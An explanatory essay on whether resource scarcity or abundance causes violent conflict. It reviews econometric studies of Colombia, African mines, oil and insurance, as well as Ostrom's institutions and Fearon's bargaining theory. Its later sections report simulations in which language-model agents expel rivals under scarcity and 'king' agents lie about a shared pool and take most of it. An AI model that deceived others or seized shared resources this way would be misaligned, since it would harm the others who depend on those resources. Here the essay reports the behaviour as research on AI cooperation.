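Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, compared two explanations for the civil wars of 1960 to 1999. One was grievance over problems such as ethnic and religious divisions, political repression and inequality. The other, which they called greed, was the ability to pay for a rebellion. Greed predicted the wars considerably better. Countries that depended more on exports of primary commodities (raw goods such as oil, metals and crops) had a higher risk of civil war. They attributed this to the opportunities for extortion that these goods give rebels.

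Attributing rebellion to "greed" claimed more than the data showed. *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics* objects that the economists Collier and Hoeffler inferred rebels' motives from a correlation, with no evidence of how rebels behave. In the version of their paper published in 2004, they wrote of opportunities for rebellion instead, and conceded that some of their economic measures could also reflect grievances.

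In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon found that small changes to the sample or to the treatment of missing values undermined the export result, even in the original data. He thought oil accounted for whatever link there was, because oil producers probably have weaker governments than other countries with the same income per person, and because oil makes a state or region more tempting to capture. He did not think the link came from oil giving rebels easy start-up money.

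In 2008, Brunnschweiler and Bulte raised the more basic objection that conflict can increase a country's dependence on resource exports, as well as result from it. Vesco and colleagues report in *Natural Resources and Conflict* that when Brunnschweiler and Bulte measured the stock of resources instead of dependence on exports, the link with conflict disappeared.

Measuring exports before a war begins does not fully solve this problem because, as Ciccone points out, political instability can disrupt production and exports before the fighting starts. Later studies therefore tended to hold fixed what each place produced and examine what happened when world prices changed.

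### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports both coffee and oil, and its civil war involved left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested both opportunity cost and the prize effect in that war. They had records of guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and casualties in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When a commodity's world price changed, they compared the change in violence between municipalities that produced a lot of it and those that produced little or none. Fighting in one town is unlikely to change a world price, so if the two are linked, the price probably affected the fighting.

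Coffee takes a lot of labour to produce, and its price fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. According to the final version of the study, from 2013, the fall led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths in coffee municipalities, relative to other areas. Wages and working hours also fell more where people grew coffee. Armed groups offered an alternative, as paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage, and guerrillas who drew no salary still received food and clothing.

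Producing oil takes expensive equipment but few workers. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14% in oil municipalities. Higher prices brought these towns more tax revenue, some of which armed groups could take. Dube and Vargas cite press reports that the mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Paramilitaries also drilled into pipelines, leaving many holes in the main one, and sold the oil.

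Dube and Vargas also checked other explanations. Farmers might have replaced coffee with coca, the source of cocaine, which could bring its own violence, but satellite images showed no such shift in the coffee areas. Oil towns might have hired paramilitaries as guards, but paramilitary massacres also rose there, which guard work doesn't easily explain. Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil.

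The direction of the coffee result is more certain than its size. The 2008 draft estimated the four increases at only 4% to 8%, but its 13% estimate for paramilitary attacks in oil-producing towns was almost the same as the final one.

Violence rose in Colombia's coffee towns when lower coffee prices reduced what people could earn by working, and in its oil towns when higher oil prices increased what people could gain by taking from others. Neither increase required a shortage of coffee or the discovery of more oil. A study that averaged the effects of the two prices might have found no effect on violence.

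### Mines in Africa

Price changes also affected violence around mines, in a study of a whole continent. Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa*, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and recorded mining and conflict in each from 1997 to 2010. For squares that either always or never had an active mine, their basic equation was:

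$$\text{conflict}_{kt}=\alpha\,(M_k\times \ln p_{kt})+F_k+F_{it}+\text{error}$$

Here conflict is 1 if square *k* had any violent event in year *t* and 0 otherwise, *M* is 1 if the square has a mine, and *p* is the world price of its main mineral. *F*<sub>k</sub> accounts for everything permanent about a square, such as mountains or a remote border, and *F*<sub>it</sub> accounts for everything that affected the whole country *i* that year, such as an election or a collapse of the government. The number of interest, α, therefore measures how violence in mining squares changed, relative to the rest of their country, as prices moved.

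A typical rise in mineral prices (one standard deviation) raised the annual chance of violence in a mining area from 16.9% to 22.5%. Berman and colleagues estimate that the boom in mineral prices over the period accounted for 14% to 24% of the average level of violence across African countries. One of their examples is from Darfur, where drought is often said to have led to war. Two Arab tribes fought there over the Jebel Amer gold mine, in a conflict that killed more than 800 people and displaced about 150,000.

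A comparison within countries can't easily distinguish new violence from violence that has moved. If a gold boom drew fighters from farmland to a mine, α would be positive even if total fighting in the country had not increased. But Berman and colleagues found that higher mineral prices also raised the risk in neighbouring squares, by about 40% as much as in the mining square. If fighters had only moved in from neighbouring squares, violence there should have fallen.

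Mines also seem to fund fighting elsewhere. After a rebel group captured a mining area, its fighting roughly tripled. A group strong enough to capture a mine might have expanded anyway, so that figure alone is weak evidence. But rebels also fought more outside their home region when the price of minerals mined inside it rose, which is harder to explain by a group's existing strength. In Gathering, by contrast, an agent that collected many apples could not use them to buy a better beam.

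Some of the violence near mines comes from rival miners, not armies. Rigterink, Ghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Competition and Violent Conflict in Africa*, used geological data to estimate where people could mine by hand. Among places with industrial mines, price changes affected conflict more than three times as much where hand mining was also feasible. Industrial and hand miners have less to fight over when only one of them can extract a deposit. Rigterink and colleagues attribute 31% to 55% of the link between mining and conflict to violent competition between the two groups.

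### Soldiers who live off the land

Food can also attract violence where it is plentiful. *Food Abundance and Violent Conflict in Africa* (Koren, 2018) uses data on local wheat and maize yields and finds that higher yields led to more conflict on average. Fighting can ruin a harvest, so violent places could look short of food even if scarcity did not start the fighting. Koren therefore used drought to isolate differences in yields that fighting had not caused, much as Miguel and colleagues used rain to isolate changes in income.

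His explanation is that most armed groups in Africa have poor supply lines and must eat what grows nearby, so they go where there is food or fight to control it. In Gheevarghese's interview with him, *Food security*, he said that local yields matter more to rebels than crop prices because war makes trade difficult. This could explain why high yields and high prices have opposite effects. A high price for an export crop raises the pay of the people who grow it, which makes them less likely to join a militia, while a field of maize can feed whoever captures it.

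Dartmouth's *Food Abundance Driving Conflict in Africa, Not Food Scarcity* (2018), a university news release, presents the study as refuting the idea that food scarcity from climate change will lead to more civil wars. That goes too far, because Koren's explanation is largely about where fighting happens. Suppose a war produces ten clashes a year in each of two districts. Drought then ruins the crops in one, and its soldiers move to the other, which now has all 20 clashes. The district with more food is more violent, but the drought hasn't changed the total amount of fighting. Drought could even make a war more likely to start in the country as a whole while drawing soldiers to the districts with the most food.

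Like the rainfall studies, the method can also give misleading results if drought affects conflict in other ways, for example by driving away civilians whom soldiers might have attacked. Marshall Burke, who helped produce the estimates linking heat to conflict, published a comment on the study in 2018, and Koren replied the same year.

### Oil that rebels can reach and oil they cannot

Oil offers a cleaner comparison between wealth that rebels can seize (onshore oil) and wealth they cannot (offshore oil). In *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022) studied 132 countries from 1962 to 2009. On average, a rise in the oil price had no clear effect on conflict, but it made escalation more likely in countries whose oil was mostly onshore and less likely in those whose oil was mostly offshore.

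For a large onshore oil producer like Iraq, a typical price rise increased the probability of escalation by 3 percentage points, or 28% of its average. For Azerbaijan, which produces mainly offshore, a typical price rise lowered the probability by 1.6 points, or 39% of the average. Price rises made escalation more likely when more than about 38% of a country's oil was onshore, and less likely below that share.

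Andersen and colleagues explain the switch with a model in which oil is both a prize and a source of money for weapons. If *n* is the onshore share of production and rebels loot a share *d* of the onshore oil, they receive *dn* of the total and the government receives the rest. A price rise then strengthens the rebels relative to the government when:

$$n>\frac{1}{d\,(1+\gamma)}$$

γ is the percentage an extra dollar adds to the rebels' fighting capacity, divided by the percentage it adds to the army's. It can be large because a dollar makes more difference to a small rebel group than to a national army. For example, with invented numbers, if rebels loot a fifth of onshore oil and γ is 9, a price rise strengthens them more than the army once over half of the oil is onshore. If guards cut the looting to a tenth, a price rise never strengthens the rebels more than the army.

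A price rise can also escalate conflict while strengthening the government relative to the rebels. The rebels are then less likely to win, but victory is worth so much more that they fight harder. In the model, this happens when the onshore share is just below the formula's threshold.

Aceh, in Indonesia, and Angola illustrate the difference. In Aceh, the discovery of oil and gas, mostly onshore, and the 1973 price rise helped build a separatist movement, which attacked the government in 1976. In Angola, offshore oil production doubled at the end of the 1990s, and the government borrowed against future oil income, bought weapons and defeated the rebel movement UNITA as a conventional army. The extra money at first led to more fighting, so a study that ended in 1999 would have reached the wrong conclusion about the windfall's effect on peace.

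Offshore drilling takes costly technology, so countries that drill at sea may also differ from others in other ways. Andersen and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself as prices change. They also found that price rises increased the number and strength of rebel groups in countries that drill on land but strengthened the government in those that drill at sea, as their explanation requires.

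### What the reviews found

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) is the most useful review of these price studies. It covers 46 natural experiments, selected from 3,346 records, that all use changes in world prices that were plausibly independent of local conflict. Blair and colleagues could put 88 estimates from 37 of the studies on a common scale. The table gives figures from their 2020 draft, which show the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks statistically significant results at the 5% level.

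| Commodity | Estimates | Average for the studies reviewed | Average if true effects vary between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021* | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | 0.010* | 0.010* |
| Minerals that people can mine by hand | 16 | 0.004* | 0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| All types together | 88 | −0.001 | 0.004 |

Prices seem to have no effect when all the commodities are combined because, as in Colombia, farm products and oil have opposite effects. The estimates look tiny partly because violence is rare in most places. If an area has violence in 1% of months, a fall of 0.021 standard deviations is about 0.2 percentage points, or a fifth of its violent months. Blair and colleagues calculate that a 190% rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%.

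The average effect for farm products is a less reliable guide to places that nobody has studied, because it is no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows the true effect to differ between settings. Some of the exceptions fit the theory. Higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the bananas, but not where small, labour-intensive farms did. The absence of an effect for commercial mines rests on four estimates, so it is weak evidence against the findings of Berman and colleagues, whose data covered mostly large mines. Hand miners working nearby could also account for some of the violence around those mines.

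Civil wars seemed to be another exception, because the review's only study of farm prices and the start of civil wars found little effect. Ciccone traced this to the study's price index, which used export shares that changed over time and so mixed price changes with changes in what countries produced. With fixed shares, a typical rise in farm prices cut the risk of a civil war starting by about 30% across 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. The objection to Collier and Hoeffler's measure of resource wealth was similar.

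Reviews that mix many kinds of study are harder to interpret. Vesco and colleagues collected 922 estimates from 41 articles, 838 on abundance and 84 on scarcity. They compared *t*-values, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A value above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant. The average was 1.24 for abundance and 0.89 for scarcity, both in the direction of more conflict. The medians were lower, at 1.13 and 0.20. Because *t*-values also grow with the amount of data, these averages don't show which effect is larger.

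The effect again depended on the type of resource. Vesco and colleagues found more conflict where minerals, fossil fuels and drugs were abundant and where land and vegetation were scarce, but less where water was scarce. Studies that measured resources as a stock found weaker effects of abundance, as Brunnschweiler and Bulte would expect. The more detailed findings deserve less trust because the full model had 25 explanatory variables and at most 41 articles.

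Koubi, Spilker and colleagues reviewed research on both scarcity and abundance in *Do Natural Resources Matter for Interstate and Intrastate Armed Conflict?* (2014). They found rather weak support for the idea that scarcity leads to conflict and some support for the idea that abundance does. O'Brochta's *A meta-analysis of natural resources and conflict* (2019) combined 69 studies and found no overall relationship between resources and conflict, though using primary commodity exports as the measure of resources affected the results. The disagreement with Vesco and colleagues about scarcity is smaller than it looks, because the average effect they found for scarcity is also weak and their clearest support for it concerns land and vegetation.

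### Putting seizable wealth into a simulation

The abundance that goes with peace in Gathering is a special case, because one agent cannot pick all the apples and cannot store, sell or lose the ones it picks. An oil field holds far more oil than one person could use, but whoever controls it can sell the surplus, so there is always more to gain by taking the field.

Adding a chest to the harvester model changes its prediction. Without the chest, at two apples per step, an attacker loses eight apples and gains nothing. Suppose the chest yields *v* apples per step to whichever agent holds it, and removing the holder gives the attacker the chest for 25 steps. The net gain from attacking is then 25*v* − 8, so an attack is worthwhile if the chest yields more than 0.32 apples per step. Adding more loose apples to the field would not remove this motive, because neither agent can pick any faster.

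A fuller simulation of seizable wealth would need several things that Gathering lacks:

- goods that agents can store, sell and steal, with no limit on how much is useful to them
- a source of wealth in one place, small enough for one agent or group to hold
- a way to spend wealth on fighting, such as a beam that removes rivals for longer
- safe work elsewhere, with pay that the experimenter can change separately
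- a version of the source that only its owner can draw on, like offshore oil

*TerraLingua*'s abundant world had part of this, since its agents could take each other's stored energy. In a world with all five features, an experimenter could try to reproduce the pattern found in Colombia by training new agents under each combination of high and low reward for safe work and high and low income from the source. Lower reward for work and higher income from the source should each lead to more attacks. If only the owner could draw on the source, higher income from it should lead to fewer attacks, at least once the owner had spent some of it on defence.

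The experimenter should count attacks both near the source and across the whole map, then repeat the count with agents unable to buy weapons. If attacks rose near the source but the total stayed the same, the wealth would have moved the fighting without adding to it. If the total rose only when agents could buy weapons, the wealth would be increasing conflict mainly by funding weapons rather than by giving agents something to fight over.

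## Checking which institutions stand between shortage and violence

Gathering had no rules about who could pick which apple, and its agents had no way to make any. People who share something scarce usually have rules, which may be why so many shortages pass without violence. An institution is a rule, agreement or body that settles who gets what and what happens to rule-breakers. The best way to test an institution's effect is to compare the same shortage with and without it.

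Sceptics object that rules may fail when there is not enough for everyone, and that they may mostly protect whoever was strong enough to write them. The evidence on people moderately supports the view that rules can keep a shortage peaceful, especially rules that compensate people for part of what they lose. The experiments on AI agents lend more support to the sceptics, although almost none of them gave the agents a way to fight.

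### Taking turns at the best fishing spots

The history of the fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, is close to a comparison of the same shortage with and without rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom retold it in *Governing the Commons* (1990). By the early 1970s, fishers were competing for a limited number of good spots, sometimes violently. Over about ten years, members of the local cooperative worked out a rota. Each September they listed the eligible fishers and the fishing sites and drew lots. Each fisher then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the best sites.

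The rota did not increase the number of fish. It needed little policing, because anyone who went to a good site on the wrong day would find its rightful user already there. A single before-and-after history can't rule out the effect of other changes during those ten years, but it shows that the same people could share the same scarce sites with much less trouble.

Many scholars had thought that self-interested people would have peace and security only if a government imposed them, a view that Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, associates with Hobbes among others. She compared communities whose rules had lasted for generations with communities whose rules had failed. The lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, which Ostrom (2002) calls design principles:

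- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in line with what they contribute.
- Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
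- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Where the resource is large, local groups belong to larger ones.

These conditions help rules last, but lasting rules don't necessarily keep the peace. A village with a clear boundary around its pasture may manage it well partly by turning away herders who have nowhere else to go.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied talk and punishment in the laboratory. Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. In some versions, members could talk, or pay a fee to fine another member. The table shows the share of the possible gain from the resource that groups obtained when each member had 25 tokens per round.

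| What members could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then adopt fines by their own choice | 93% | 90% |

When members could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off than with no fines at all. They used the shared resource more carefully but spent so much on punishing each other, sometimes apparently in revenge, that most of the benefit disappeared. Fines helped most when the group had agreed what they were for. The 90% figure may slightly overstate the benefit of agreed fines, because those groups chose to have fines and may have been more cooperative to begin with.

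Talking also helped less when people could put far more strain on the same resource. Groups that talked repeatedly obtained nearly all of the possible gain when each person had ten tokens, but 73% of it when each had 25.

### Rivers between states and wells between villages

Aaron Wolf and colleagues at Oregon State University collected records of 1,831 dealings between countries over shared rivers from the second half of the twentieth century. About two thirds were cooperative. Only 37 were violent disputes, and 30 of those were between Israel and one of its neighbours. Dry climates did not predict disputes well. Wolf's team thought the risk was highest where conditions changed faster than institutions could adapt, for example when one country built a large dam without a treaty with the countries downstream.

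Countries that get on well are more likely to sign treaties, so peace along a river with a treaty doesn't prove that the treaty kept the peace. India and Pakistan are a more informative case because they did not get on. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in three western ones, and it survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, which were fought over other matters. But India suspended the treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, and the treaty could not force India to keep complying.

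A rule can prevent a quarrel while serving the strong, as in the 1959 Nile agreement between Egypt and Sudan. It allowed Egypt to use 55.5 billion cubic metres of water a year and Sudan 18.5 billion. Ethiopia, where most of the water comes from, was not a party and got no share.

Counts of local violence look much worse than Wolf's record. The Pacific Institute, a research group in California, recorded about 350 violent incidents involving water in 2023, roughly 50% more than in 2022. The two records are compatible because Wolf's covers dealings between governments, while the institute's includes villagers fighting over a well. Treaties between governments do little to settle such local disputes. The institute also counts attacks on waterworks in wars that began for other reasons, and better reporting may explain part of the rise.

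### Paying people through a bad year

A rota or a treaty divides up whatever there is. Insurance leaves the shortage as it is and compensates the people it hurts.

Kenya introduced such a scheme for herders in 2010. Satellites measure drought damage to vegetation in each insurance district, so nobody has to inspect dead cattle. If the damage passes a set threshold, every insured household in the district receives a payment, often by mobile phone. Droughts often lead to fights because herders without insurance keep extra animals as savings and have to take them to places where other people farm or graze.

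Gehring and Schaudt (2023), in *Insuring Peace*, divided Kenya into squares of about ten kilometres and recorded whether each had any conflict in each period from 2001 to 2020. They then asked whether low rainfall in the surrounding area led to less conflict once insurance had become available there. In simplified form, their equation is:

$$\text{conflict} = \delta_1 D + \delta_2 I + \delta_3 (D \times I) + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

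*D* is the lack of rain nearby and *I* is the insurance cover nearby. The estimates were 0.0692 for δ<sub>1</sub> and −0.0158 for δ<sub>3</sub>, so one standard deviation more cover reduced the effect of drought by about 23%. For example, if rainfall across the area fell by 20%, the chance of conflict in a square would rise by about 1.5 percentage points with average cover and 1.2 points with the additional cover. The average chance was about 2.5%. (Gehring and Schaudt write that a deficit of one percentage point raises the risk by 6.92 points, but they measure rain in logarithms, so the correct figure is about 0.07.)

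The government did not choose the first districts at random, and the scheme spread in only a few steps, so something else about those districts could explain the result. When the researchers randomly shuffled the rollout many times, 5.3% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large in either direction. They also found no sign that drought had caused less conflict in these areas before the insurance arrived. Conflicts involving a herding group took place closer to its homeland once insurance was available there, which supports the idea that herders no longer had to travel as far. The researchers knew where insurance was offered but not who bought it. They cite a randomised programme in southern Ethiopia that partly fills this gap, in which herders who took up insurance were less likely to experience conflict.

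Insurance may increase conflict when times are good. In *Weathering conflict*, Jensen, Lopez-Rivas and colleagues followed households in Kenya and Ethiopia over 40 seasons. Insurance payments reduced conflict during droughts, but being insured increased conflict in rainy seasons with plenty of pasture. Perhaps insurance allowed herders to take more risks in raiding. On average, insurance still reduced conflict.

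From 2006, India's national employment scheme guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid manual labour a year at the minimum wage. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, compared the link between monsoon rain and insurgent violence before and after the scheme reached each district. Before the scheme, a poor monsoon meant low wages at harvest and more violence. Afterwards, both links disappeared. When monsoon rain was 1% lower, participation in the scheme rose by about 0.46%, consistent with people using it as insurance. Fetzer told SabrangIndia that conflict fell by up to 50% in the districts that depended most on the monsoon.

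Khanna and Zimmermann, in *Guns and butter?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. The scheme began in the poorest districts, so they compared districts just poor enough to get it early with districts that narrowly missed out. The early districts had an estimated 368 more violent incidents and 914 more deaths over the following year. The police started more of the attacks, and most of the additional victims were insurgents. Khanna and Zimmermann think that villagers who expected to benefit from the scheme began giving the police information. The direction of this result is more credible than its size. SabrangIndia's report puts casualties for the whole conflict at 5,235 between 2007 and 2013, or about 750 a year, so 914 additional deaths in one year seems too many.

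The two findings can both be true. Suppose a hypothetical district had 10 attacks after a good monsoon and 14 after a bad one. If it then had 15 attacks in the scheme's first year and eight in each later year, whatever the weather, violence would have risen at first even though rain no longer affected it. Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur (2014), in *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, found a large long-run fall in violence, concentrated in districts whose local government could run the scheme. The guarantee was law throughout rural India by 2008, but it needed competent officials to pay the wages.

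### Agents that share a lake

Most research on institutions among language-model agents builds on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its fishing version, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or ten tons each, from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers.

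Piatti and colleagues also built versions with a pasture and a polluted river, and tested models from 2024 or earlier. Most models never kept the resource alive for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. Letting agents talk cut overuse by 21%, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did helped considerably. When a greedy newcomer joined a group that had already settled down, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. In one run, the older members persuaded the newcomer to take less.

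Agents in GovSim can ruin the lake but cannot harm a rival directly, so the simulation measures overuse rather than conflict. It also has no binding rules, so any agent can take 40 tons after all of them have agreed to take 10 each.

### Letting the agents write laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added binding rules and varied how much the lake could provide. In this simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents each need seven fish per round for up to 12 rounds. An agent that catches too few uses its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

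After fishing, agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, fine agents, move fish between accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. Before the agents vote, software runs each proposal on a copy of the game and reports the effects. Any law that a majority supports applies automatically in every later round, so an agent that promises to take 10 fish can't then take 40 if a law forbids it.

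Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition, for 40 runs per condition. The main outcome was whether the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A community that expelled some of its members could still count as a success.

| Lake's capacity | Catch a full lake can sustain per round | What five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
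| Falls to 65 | 32.5 by the end | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 by the end | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help only where there was enough for everyone, and even there the evidence is weak. Rehm paired runs with the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the community with laws succeeded, and in three only the one without. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six such tests, and the p-value corrected for that is .211.

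When the lake's capacity falls to 65, the agents could in principle have covered the later shortfall exactly by saving fish early, because a full lake of 100 can provide 15 more fish per round than they need. Almost no community managed this, with or without laws. When capacity falls to 56, the lake can eventually feed only four agents, who need seven fish each, or 28 in total, and no rule about sharing the catch can change that.

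Rehm then gave communities facing the worst lake a treasury of 100 fish at the start. Successful runs rose from one in 40 to 11 in 40, and proposals to expel members almost stopped. All five agents survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. At worst the lake falls seven fish short per round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury held enough to feed everyone. Like the Kenyan insurance, the treasury covered the loss without removing its cause.

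Even so, 29 of the 40 communities failed while their treasuries held the fish they needed. The game did not distribute the fish automatically, so the agents had to pass a law to do it, and they also had to avoid ruining the lake. A reserve was not enough without a working rule for using it, much as India's work guarantee reduced violence mainly where officials could run it.

### Voting to remove a rival

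Expelling a member counts as conflict even if a majority approves it, because it removes a rival to keep a resource. It is also one way for the remaining agents to survive in the worst lake.

Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals were laws that would have expelled someone, according to a trial run, and only 1.6% of those passed. In the worst lake, most such bills tried to remove two or more agents at once, often including the bill's author. Agents rarely voted for these bills, whether or not they would have been removed. When Rehm let the models reason at greater length, they proposed and passed more expulsions, and the success rate rose to 27.5%, the same as with the treasury. All 11 of these successes involved a smaller group. Communities that share their savings and communities that expel members can therefore have the same survival rate.

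One part of the study gives fairly direct evidence that scarcity makes agents more willing to expel each other. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and made two versions, one that would expel an agent in a later round and one that would raise that agent's catch limit instead. He asked the models to vote on each version at different levels of scarcity. When fish were plentiful, the expulsion version got 22.6 percentage points less support than the other. Under moderate scarcity, the gap was 5.2 points. Under the worst scarcity, the expulsion version got 2.8 points more support. The motive need not be greed, since expelling one agent might save the other four.

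How the ballot described the law mattered even more. Agents approved an immediate expulsion 8.3% of the time when the trial run named the victim, and 54.7% when the expulsion lay in the future and the ballot named nobody. The agents had not overlooked the expulsion, since about two thirds of the written explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned it.

Procedural rules also protected agents from each other. In a separate set of votes, Rehm told some voters that the community required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning before any removal. The bill met none of these conditions, and support for removing another agent fell by 28 points. Telling voters that the removed agent would die lowered support by only 10 points. These results fit Ostrom's emphasis on graduated penalties, although agents may act differently in a game they have been playing for 12 rounds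 than when voting on a described situation.

The study cannot show whether laws prevent fighting, because its agents could not attack each other in the runs without laws. A fuller version would let any agent seize a rival's savings and compare the number of seizures with and without lawmaking at each level of supply. The closest evidence on AI agents is that *TerraLingua*'s agents were less aggressive under the same scarcity when they could read each other's notes, although nothing enforced any rules the notes contained. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, fighting protected the apples, though a catch limit might have done so peacefully.

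### Elected leaders, bosses and kings

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Before each round of fishing, four candidates proposed plans and the other agents voted. The winner's plan guided the group but was not binding. Across all models, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders.

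How long groups lasted depended largely on who led them. When GPT-4o agents were told to be truthful, groups without a leader lasted an average of 1.9 of six rounds, and groups with elected leaders lasted 4.5. Groups lasted 5.8 rounds under a permanent leader told to care about the group, but only 1.1 under a permanent competitive leader. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group, so elections protected groups from the worst leaders but did not always give them the best one. The comparison with leaderless groups slightly favors elections, because some losing candidates had been told to be generous and took few fish, which helped the lake whoever won.

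*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when a leader can take more than everyone else. Four agents shared a pool that started at $120 and doubled after each round, up to that amount. In the equal version, everyone chose at the same time and could take up to $30. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took, but could still take only $30. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it.

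| Version | Fall in survival rate compared with equal agents, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| Boss | 34.5% |
| King | 72.7% |
| King who can lie | 87.3% |

Each $3 that an agent takes from the pool earns it $1, but every agent also receives a quarter of whatever remains, so taking $3 costs each of the four agents 75 cents. Agents are tempted to take because the taker still gains 25 cents overall, while the other three lose $2.25 between them. In a single round, a king does best by taking everything, but over 12 rounds this destroys a pool that would have kept growing back.

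GPT-4o held back as king, and its pool survived every run under an honest king and 60% of runs when the king could lie. The pool of GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, survived all 12 rounds under a boss but never under a king, so greater capability did not lead to more restraint. Borah modelled the games on an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) with 280 people in groups of four, in which unequal power also damaged cooperation.

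These results support the objection that rules can serve the strong, though the strong often ruined themselves too. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini took about 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round. Rehm's results give little reason to hand power to a single agent in an emergency. In the worst lake, when one agent could pass laws without a vote, all its proposals to expel members took effect, yet only 15% of communities succeeded. The difference from majority rule could have been chance. Neither Borah nor Faulkner and colleagues compared scarce supplies with plentiful ones, so it is still unknown whether leaders take a larger share when supplies are scarce.

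## Judging whether competition among AI systems would escalate

An agent in Gathering could get more apples only by picking faster or by shooting. Deployed AI systems, and the firms that own them, can also make deals. Fighting uses up time, money or the resource itself, so it leaves less to share. Scarcity explains why two parties want the same thing, but not why they would fight over it instead of dividing it.

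### Why rivals fail to share

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked this question about states. In his example, two parties have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each party (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If *p* is party A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war as shares of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share *x* is in this range:

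$$p-c_A \;<\; x \;<\; p+c_B$$

The range here is 0.3 to 0.7. If a shortage cut the prize to $50 and war still cost each party $20, war would be worth only $5 to each, and both would prefer any share from 0.1 to 0.9 to war. A smaller prize therefore makes a deal easier to find, unless the resource becomes more valuable as it runs short.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might still fight. (The numbers below extend his example and are not his.)

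One cause of war is private information. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. War is worth $50 to a strong A and $10 to a weak one. B can guarantee peace by offering $50, which leaves B with $50. If B offers $10, only a weak A accepts. But if B thinks there is a 75% chance that A is weak, the low offer earns B $70 on average, including the cases that end in war. B does better by accepting a 25% risk of war. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

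Fearon found this problem in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not have convinced the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

Another reason is that nobody can enforce the deal. If whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, attacking first is worth $55 to either party, and no split of $100 gives both of them $55. Both would prefer an even split to a war they start simultaneously, but each would gain by breaking the agreement first. If the first attacker wins only 60% of the time, attacking first is worth $40, and any split that gives each party between $40 and $60 would hold. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. He thought they mostly make other causes of war worse by leaving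 fewer deals that would last.

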